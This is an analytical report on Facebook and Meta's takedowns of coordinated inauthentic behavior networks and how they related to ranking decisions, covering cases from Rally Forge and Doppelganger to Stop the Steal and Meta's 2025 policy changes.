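Rally Forge was a marketing firm working for Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, and the Inclusive Conservation Group. Its workers commented on news articles and public figures' posts, most recently on the Pages of outlets such as The New York Times and Fox News. They praised Donald Trump, criticized Joe Biden and defended trophy hunting. Some of the accounts had posed as left-leaning in 2018. The Washington Post reported in September 2020 that this campaign was paying teenagers to post its messages, and Facebook then began investigating. On October 8, Facebook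 announced that it had removed the network in a post by Gleicher, also titled *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*. It banned Rally Forge and announced no penalty for either client, but said it was still investigating linked networks.

This case was harder to judge than one in which a Russian pretends to be from Texas. The commenters were apparently Americans discussing their own election, and campaigns openly pay people to telephone voters and read them a script. By 2020 the operation was also doing less to hide who ran its accounts. Many were what Facebook called "thinly veiled personas", whose names were slight variations on those of the people behind them. If those people had used their exact names and not disclosed that they were paid, Facebook would have had no fake accounts to act on, but readers would still have mistaken paid comments for spontaneous ones. Facebook could therefore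 use the rule more reliably against false names than against false popularity, which the campaign was meant to create.

Gleicher wrote that domestic campaigns blur "the line between healthy public debate and manipulation", called for a wider discussion of what counts as acceptable political advocacy, and published recommendations for legislation. Hired firms make the line harder to draw because they need not share their clients' politics. Nimmo and Agranovich described a Mexican network that supported two rivals for the same elected post. In May 2021, according to Carrier Management, Gleicher told reporters that most of the activity, by volume, came from people "motivated by money".

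### France and Russia in Africa

In December 2020, Facebook removed the rival French and Russian networks in Africa, an unusual test of its claim to treat networks the same way regardless of who was behind them. The two were competing for influence in the Central African Republic shortly before an election there. The French operators posed as locals, praised the French military and accused Russia of interfering in the vote. The Russian operators supported the country's government and criticized French policy. Gleicher and Agranovich (2020) wrote in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia* that members of the two networks befriended each other, argued in the comments and accused the other side of being fake.

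| Origin and main targets | Facebook accounts | Pages | Groups | Instagram accounts | Page followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: Central African Republic, Mali | 84 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 4,700 | None listed |
| Russia: Central African Republic | 61 | 29 | 7 | 1 | 263,000 | $38,000 |
| Russia: Libya, Sudan, Syria | 197 | 122 | 16 | 15 | 5.7 million | $186,000 |

Facebook told the Associated Press that it had never before acted against a network tied to individuals associated with a Western government, according to NDTV. It removed the French and Russian networks on the same day under the same policy, and described them in nearly the same words, as having "links to individuals associated with" the French military in one case and the IRA's past activity in the other. Graphika and Stanford's *More Troll Kombat* notes that Facebook did not attribute the French network to the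 French government or the military as an institution.

Facebook also applied the rule to Western and pro-Western operators once it had found them. In August 2020, alongside Peace Data, it removed a network linked to CLS Strategies, an American communications firm. The network targeted Venezuela, Mexico and Bolivia, had about 509,000 Page followers and had spent $3.6 million on ads. In 2026 Meta removed a network whose operators promoted support for Ukraine's military. These cases suggest even-handedness, but they don't show whether Facebook searched for such operators as hard as it searched for Russian ones.

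### The totals

Facebook removed more than 100 networks between 2017 and August 2020. Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) reports another 52 removed in 2021, most of which targeted audiences in their own countries. Later running totals break the networks down by origin.

| Date | Networks since 2017 | Countries of origin | Leading origins | Domestic share |
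|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | More than 150 | More than 50 | Russia, then Iran | About half |
| December 2022 | More than 200 | 68 | Russia 34, Iran 29, Mexico 13 | Two-thirds wholly or partly domestic |
| August 2026 | "Hundreds" | 81 | Russia 53, Iran 41, China 14 | Not given |

Facebook's counts include only the networks it found and chose to classify as CIB. They also count every network equally, although one Russian network had only three accounts and another was among the largest Facebook ever removed. In the May 2021 figures, more domestic networks targeted Myanmar than any other country, but those networks were relatively small.

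The domestic share is hard to track over time. The rise from half to two-thirds may come partly from counting networks that were only "partly" domestic. In Meta's August 2026 report, none of the nine networks in the general case studies targeted only people in its own country. Domestic deception may have declined, or Meta may now investigate or publish less of it.

Russian operations against Americans were only part of the problem. The United States was the most frequent target overall, with 34 operations by December 2022, followed by Ukraine with 20 and the United Kingdom with 16. But more Russian operations targeted Ukraine and Africa than the United States. Facebook's May 2021 threat report listed domestic campaigns, along with Russia and Iran, among the top sources of networks aimed at Americans in the year before the 2020 US election.

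### Whether the takedowns worked

Facebook had some evidence that it was making operators' work harder. In all six of the 2020 cases in the first table, its automated systems had disabled some of the fake accounts before investigators removed the network. In the Rally Forge case, the systems had disabled most of the fake accounts, and Gleicher thought this was why the firm switched to thinly veiled personas. In August 2020 Facebook said it had removed about a dozen networks connected to people associated with the IRA and was finding them earlier and earlier. Gleicher later told reporters that operators had moved from large, high-volume campaigns to smaller, more targeted ones.

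That is roughly what successful enforcement would look like, but a network is also bound to look small if Facebook catches it early. Not every network shrank, either. The Russian operation in Libya, Sudan and Syria had 5.7 million Page followers in December 2020, even though it had some links to networks that Facebook had removed 14 months earlier. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic appeared to be an attempt to rebuild after the same removals.

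Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates the websites of real news organizations, is the clearest case of an operation that repeatedly returned. Meta first reported it in September 2022 and that December attributed it to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency. By late 2024 the operators were submitting large numbers of crude ads to Meta's services, mostly a line of text over an image, aimed at Germany, France and Israel. Meta says its systems typically block these ads before anyone sees them.

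In late January 2026 the activity suddenly stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March, targeting Hungary before its election, and returned to France and Germany in late May. Meanwhile, the organizations behind it started smaller campaigns with different methods. Meta removed a network of 21 assets that the Social Design Agency had used to promote invented news brands in the European Union and Ukraine. Meta attributed two other networks to ANO Dialog, a state-linked organization founded by the Moscow city government. One supported the "Strong Armenia" party before Armenia's June 2026 election and had about 9,600 Page followers and 10,400 Instagram followers. The other ran slanted opinion surveys in Moldova and elsewhere, then advertised the results as real statistics.

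Doppelganger was also active on X before the November 2026 US midterms. The security firm Alethea estimated in *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) that more than 1,000 fake accounts had produced at least 150,000 quote-posts in three days, promoting messages from some 50 invented people. Individual posts drew little authentic engagement, and X's suspensions had removed most of the quote-posts by October 10. The campaign also targeted Israel's October election, although Meta had reported that Doppelganger stopped targeting Israel on Meta's own services in May.

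Writing in August 2026 about scams, spyware and terrorist networks as well as influence operations, Meta said, "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." It argues that constant pressure raises operators' costs, lowers the quality of their campaigns and reduces their reach. The small audiences of the Doppelganger offshoots are consistent with that argument, but Meta has no measure of what the same operators would have achieved without enforcement.

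Fewer accounts or followers would not necessarily mean less influence on voters. The best-known direct evidence on influence comes from Twitter. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) surveyed about 1,500 Americans repeatedly during the 2016 campaign and measured which IRA posts could have reached them through the accounts they followed. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of it. Posts from news media and politicians were far more common than IRA posts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

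The study covered one platform and could have missed small effects, which might matter in a close election. It also did not test the effects of the IRA's posts on Facebook and Instagram or the Russian theft and leaking of emails. Still, it makes large effects from ordinary troll posts less likely. If a campaign on the scale of 2016 changed few votes, removing 15 Peace Data assets in 2020 is very unlikely to have protected many. The finding is less reassuring about perception hacking, which would do damage through news coverage and doubts about the vote count, and could affect people who never saw a post from the network.

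## How takedowns related to Civic Integrity's work on ranking

Removing a network did not change the ranking system that had distributed its posts. Ranking is the automated ordering and recommendation of posts, Pages and Groups, and it largely determines how many people see them. A takedown removes the accounts of particular people and requires evidence that they are deceiving others. A ranking change reduces the reach of a whole class of posts, whoever wrote them, without requiring such evidence or removing any accounts. This can limit operators nobody has caught, but it also reduces the audience of honest users.

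Much of the debate inside the company concerned a ranking formula that Facebook introduced in January 2018 to favor "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents in September 2021 that an early version gave a like one point, a reaction or plain reshare five, and a significant comment 30. Facebook scored posts by their predicted interactions, so a post that started an argument could rank above one that people only liked. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

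In a memo to staff that October, Facebook responded that it had based the change on research into engagement with friends and family. It added that polarization in the United States had been rising for decades before social media, and had fallen in some countries where social media use was high. These points are evidence against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, but they do not show whether the formula gave divisive posts an advantage.

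### Who did which work

Gleicher coordinated the takedowns, while Civic Integrity, led by the product manager Samidh Chakrabarti, built election tools and worked on limiting the spread of harmful political material. In March 2018 Chakrabarti described a tool that searched for foreign Pages spreading inauthentic political content before an election. His team sent suspicious accounts to the security staff, who checked whether they broke the rules. For the 2018 midterms and in 2020, Facebook brought product, security, policy and legal staff together in an election operations center.

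In The Wall Street Journal, and later in his book *Broken Code* (2023), Jeff Horwitz described friction mainly between people who proposed product changes and the executives who had to approve them. In May 2020, Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman reported on "Sparing Sharing", a proposal to reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favored. Joel Kaplan's policy team objected that it would hurt conservative publishers more than others. Mark Zuckerberg approved it only after staff cut its strength by 80%. Takedowns seldom required such a compromise, because removing a few hundred fake accounts barely affected what everyone else saw.

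The advocacy group Avaaz studied 100 Pages that often spread misinformation, according to Salon's *Facebook could have stopped 10 billion impressions from "repeat misinformers", but didn't* (2021). Avaaz estimated that the Pages would have had about 10.1 billion fewer views in the eight months before the 2020 election if Facebook had not waited until October to reduce their visibility. Their monthly interactions rose from 97 million to 277.9 million in the year to October 2020. Interest in politics would have grown in an election year anyway, so the estimate is better evidence of how many views ranking can affect than of the exact effect of the delay.

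### Troll farms with millions of readers

In October 2019 Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, completed an internal report on troll farms, professional groups that ran many Pages and posted provocative material to attract an audience. MIT Technology Review made the report public two years later in *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook before 2020 election* (2021). Operators in Kosovo and Macedonia were running about 15,000 Pages with mostly American audiences, according to excerpts on the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021). Troll farms ran Facebook's most popular Pages for Christian and Black American content. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) noted that the network, counted as a single Page, would have been the largest on Facebook by 40%.

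About 75% of the people the Pages reached had never followed any of them. The operators copied posts that had already done well elsewhere. When users liked, commented on or shared the copies, the ranking system treated this as a sign of interest and showed them to more people. The operators did not need to invent anything persuasive or build a following first, and they could earn advertising money from the traffic.

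The 140 million figure counts people who saw something from the Pages in a month and doesn't measure whether it influenced them. The figure also dates from a year before the election, although headlines presented it as being from the eve of the vote. The audience was still very large. By comparison, Facebook had told Congress in 2017 that posts by the IRA might have reached 126 million Americans over about two years. Salon quoted Allen's concern that some of the troll farm operators might have had contact with the IRA.

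Facebook removed 212 assets from Macedonia and Kosovo for CIB in March 2019, seven months before Allen's report. Removing networks one by one was not keeping up. Many of the remaining Pages may have been closer to commercial spam than to CIB, which would have made it harder for investigators to justify removing them as networks.

Allen proposed giving more weight in ranking to what he called a graph-based authority measure. According to Sydney Business Insights, he presented it as a way to counter the troll farms' reach. Google had used the same idea to rank websites, scoring a page highly if other high-scoring pages linked to it. A troll farm can collect millions of comments on copied posts, but it will find it harder to get respected publishers to cite it. Facebook already had its own version of the measure, so the change would not have required a new detection system or proof of who ran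 each Page. However, a new, honest Page also has few links and might lose reach along with the troll farms.

Facebook spokesperson Joe Osborne told MIT Technology Review that the company was already investigating the subject when Allen wrote his report, and had since set up teams, developed policies and taken "aggressive enforcement actions" against inauthentic groups. His response addressed takedowns, but Allen had mainly criticized ranking. Allen left Facebook the month he finished the report, partly because leadership had "effectively ignored" his research, according to the former employee who supplied the report. Shortly before publication in 2021, the magazine found that five of the Pages were still active.

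### Pages that posed as people

Sophie Zhang, another Facebook data scientist, found governments exploiting a different weakness. Facebook allows each person one personal account but, according to Global Voices, any number of Pages, which are meant for businesses, organizations and public figures. One real user could therefore create dozens of Pages with invented names and stock photographs, then use them to comment as if they were separate people.

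Zhang's job was to stop fake engagement, most of which was unrelated to politics. She told British parliamentarians that she investigated political networks as a kind of moonlighting, according to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). In Honduras, she found a network boosting the president. Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half to act, although Zhang had personally briefed Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity. She said everyone agreed the situation was terrible, but there was no agreement that it deserved a higher priority.

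In July 2019 Facebook removed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages from the Honduran network. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras*, Gleicher (2019) linked some of the activity to people managing social media for the government. Zhang said the network returned immediately. Twitter later removed more than 3,000 accounts that it attributed to the president's administration, and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center connected that operation to Facebook's 2019 case.

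The Azerbaijani network was larger. Facebook announced on October 8, 2020 that it had removed the network and linked it to the youth union of the ruling party. The operators praised President Ilham Aliyev and attacked the opposition in comments on other people's Pages. They appeared to work regular weekday shifts, and most of the engagement with their comments seemed to come from the network itself. Facebook's *October 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) lists 589 Facebook accounts, 437 Instagram accounts and 7,665 Pages in the network, which accounted for 96% of all the Pages in that month's 14 takedowns.

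This case did not fit neatly under a rule about fake accounts. Gleicher wrote that the operators had some fake accounts but "primarily relied on authentic accounts" to create the Pages, so on a strict reading fake accounts were not central. But in the same announcement Facebook based the removals on "fictitious accounts and personas", in effect treating a Page that posed as a person as a false identity. The policy could therefore cover what Zhang had found, and the long delays seem to have had more to do with priorities than with the wording of the rule.

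The Verge (2021) reported a 14-month delay over Azerbaijan. The removal came less than four weeks after BuzzFeed News published details of Zhang's farewell memo on September 14 (Popovich, 2020, *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Failed to Act on Worldwide Political Manipulation*). Gleicher credited an internal investigation into fake engagement and did not mention Zhang. According to Panorama.am's *Facebook removes a troll farm connected to Azerbaijan's ruling party* (2020), BuzzFeed News saw the takedown as confirmation of the memo, but the timing does not prove that publicity forced Facebook to act.

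Facebook had fired Zhang that autumn after nearly three years at the company, Ortutay (2021) reported in *Facebook whistleblower* for the Associated Press. The company told The Verge that it fundamentally disagreed with her account of its priorities. It said it had removed more than 100 CIB networks, about half of them domestic, and investigated each issue before acting. The number shows that Facebook did pursue governments and parties at home, but not why these two cases took so long.

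Zhang thought takedowns were slow partly because the staff who decided how to enforce the rules also had to maintain good relations with governments. Fake accounts tied to a politician were often harder to remove than others, which gave leaders an incentive to cheat openly. Outside complaints could speed up a takedown because the complainant could threaten to go to the press, but Azerbaijan's government was very unlikely to report its own network.

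Zhang did not think removing fake accounts would solve the problem of misinformation. In her experience, real people spread most of it because they believed it. Before the 2019 British election, many users copied and pasted the same false story about a sick child at a Leeds hospital, each claiming to know a senior nurse there. Outsiders suspected a fake network, but she and her colleagues found no evidence of one. For content like this, Zhang suggested limiting chains of reshares or showing posts in chronological order.

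### Stop the Steal

On election night in November 2020, the activist Kylie Jane Kremer created a Facebook Group called "Stop the Steal", which promoted the false claim that Donald Trump's opponents were stealing the election. It gained more than 300,000 members in 24 hours. Facebook removed it on November 5 after finding high levels of hate and incitement in the comments, and copies quickly replaced it.

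An internal task force reviewed the company's response in March 2021, and BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* revealed the findings the following month. Staff had assessed each Group separately and removed it only if it crossed a threshold for violations. Many individual posts broke no rule, but nearly 43% of Stop the Steal Groups had at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as violence and incitement, compared with 0.89% of all civic Groups.

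The Stop the Steal movement was organized, but mostly by real people. The full text of the review, published by BuzzFeed News, shows that 67% of those who joined did so through invitations, and that 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest Group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of them also administered other Stop the Steal Groups. Most of the 137 had probably hidden where they lived, which might count as deception, but the review found that the majority of the movement's administrators were "authentic". The review concluded, "We have little policy around coordinated authentic harm."

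They recommended combining network investigations with measures short of removal. Facebook had already limited invitations to 100 per person per day, and it added a temporary hourly limit for some new Groups. Both limits only partly slowed growth. Staff had more success with the Patriot Party, an attempt to found a new pro-Trump party. They traced its links to Stop the Steal and restricted Groups that people joined in large numbers after Facebook had disabled their old ones. The Patriot Party never grew as large as Stop the Steal. The review credited lessons from the earlier movement, though the new party also had fewer celebrity supporters and competed with Stop the Steal for members.

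Joan Donovan, a disinformation researcher then at Harvard, told BuzzFeed News that Facebook had insisted on "inauthenticity" as its standard for taking action and ignored how its products helped real people organize. Facebook replied that the review was "not a definitive report" and that it had taken other steps, including removing the original Group and labeling candidates' posts about the vote count.

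Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity in December 2020, between the election and the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Frances Haugen, a former member of the team, later said that employees took this as a sign that the company thought the danger was over. Rosen replied that Facebook had moved the work into a larger central team so other areas could benefit. The reorganization may have made the response worse, but it cannot explain the main failures described in the review, because a month earlier the first Groups had already spread and staff had struggled to treat them as one movement.

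### Coordinated social harm

In September 2021 Gleicher announced a policy against "coordinated social harm" by networks made up mainly of real accounts. It applied when a tightly organized group systematically broke Facebook's rules to cause harm on or off the platform. Facebook could reduce such a network's reach or remove its core. Unlike the CIB policy, this one depended on content, because members had to be breaking rules on matters such as incitement, hate speech or health misinformation.

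Facebook first used the policy against people associated with Querdenken, a German movement opposed to the government's COVID-19 restrictions. It removed fewer than 150 accounts, Pages and Groups and blocked links to the network's websites. Gleicher said the operators had used real and duplicate accounts to spread posts that broke the rules, and that Facebook was not banning all Querdenken content. Facebook announced the removals ten days before Germany's federal election.

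The free-speech objection is that Facebook was now choosing which political movements to weaken. Querdenken's supporters were mostly ordinary citizens criticizing their own government, and they could lose their accounts partly because of what others in their network had done. The Stop the Steal review had noted that democratic and human rights movements may use the same methods to grow quickly. In October 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Facebook was increasingly suppressing movements it considered dangerous, including Querdenken and the Patriot Party.

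The policy was limited to groups that repeatedly broke existing rules, so Facebook could argue that it made no new opinion punishable. But Gleicher's announcement did not say how many members had to break the rules, or how often, before a movement counted as a harmful network. Outsiders could not easily predict which group Facebook would act against next, and Facebook could no longer defend its decision as independent of content.

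The objection also applies to reducing reach instead of removing accounts. When a British peer asked whether a regulator should be able to make platforms slow the spread of posts, Zhang warned that Russia could use the same power against protesters.

### Haugen's testimony and Gleicher's answer

Haugen had worked on political misinformation in Civic Integrity before moving to counter-espionage, which looked for foreign states using the platform to spy on people. She copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to Congress, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Horwitz. The documents included the Stop the Steal review, according to CNN.

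On October 5, 2021, Haugen told a Senate subcommittee that the company's "consistent understaffing" of its counter-espionage, information operations and counter-terrorism teams was a national security issue. She said her own team could handle only about a third of the cases it knew of. Two weeks later, Zhang told British parliamentarians that the teams working on integrity, investigations and takedowns were "chronically underresourced". If they were right, even networks that clearly broke the rules may have survived because nobody had time to look at them.

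Facebook responded that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision meeting with the top executives. It also said it disagreed with her account of many of the issues. The company had recently said that 40,000 people worked on safety and security, but that total covered far more people than the specialists Haugen was talking about, so it did not disprove her claim about them.

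That summer, Gleicher's interviewers in *Coordinating Inauthentic Behavior With Facebook’s Head of Security Policy* (Patja, Douek and colleagues, 2021) raised the broader criticism that Facebook's design encourages the circulation of the same incendiary content he was trying to remove. The threat report his team had just published did treat product design as part of the defense. CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) described this "adversarial design" as making tactics such as fake accounts less effective or harder to use. That would help against an operator with invented profiles but do little about a real person whose angry posts the ranking system favored.

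### Political content after 2021

Facebook changed how it ranked political content, partly because users had complained of seeing too much of it. In February 2021 it began testing a reduction in political content in News Feed, and later that year it gave less weight to predictions of whether people would comment on or share political posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that a stronger version reduced views of reputable news publishers more than views of less trusted outlets, and led users to complain more about misinformation. In 2024 Meta stopped recommending political posts on Instagram and Threads from accounts that users did not follow, unless users chose to see such posts.

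In January 2025, Meta reversed its reduction of political content. Kaplan, by then its global policy chief, called the reduction "pretty blunt" and announced a more personalized approach. Facebook would treat political posts from people and Pages that a user followed more like other content, ranking them by signals such as what the user liked or viewed. All three services would recommend more political content to people who seemed to want it and give users more control over how much they saw. Meta also said it would end most demotions of posts that its systems had flagged only as possible violations. In the United States, it would stop demoting posts for being rated false by fact-checkers.

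Facebook kept its ban on CIB through these changes, but the personalized approach gives undetected operators more opportunity to reach people. If someone regularly engages with political posts, the system can take that as interest in politics and recommend more of them, including posts from accounts whose owners are not who they claim to be.
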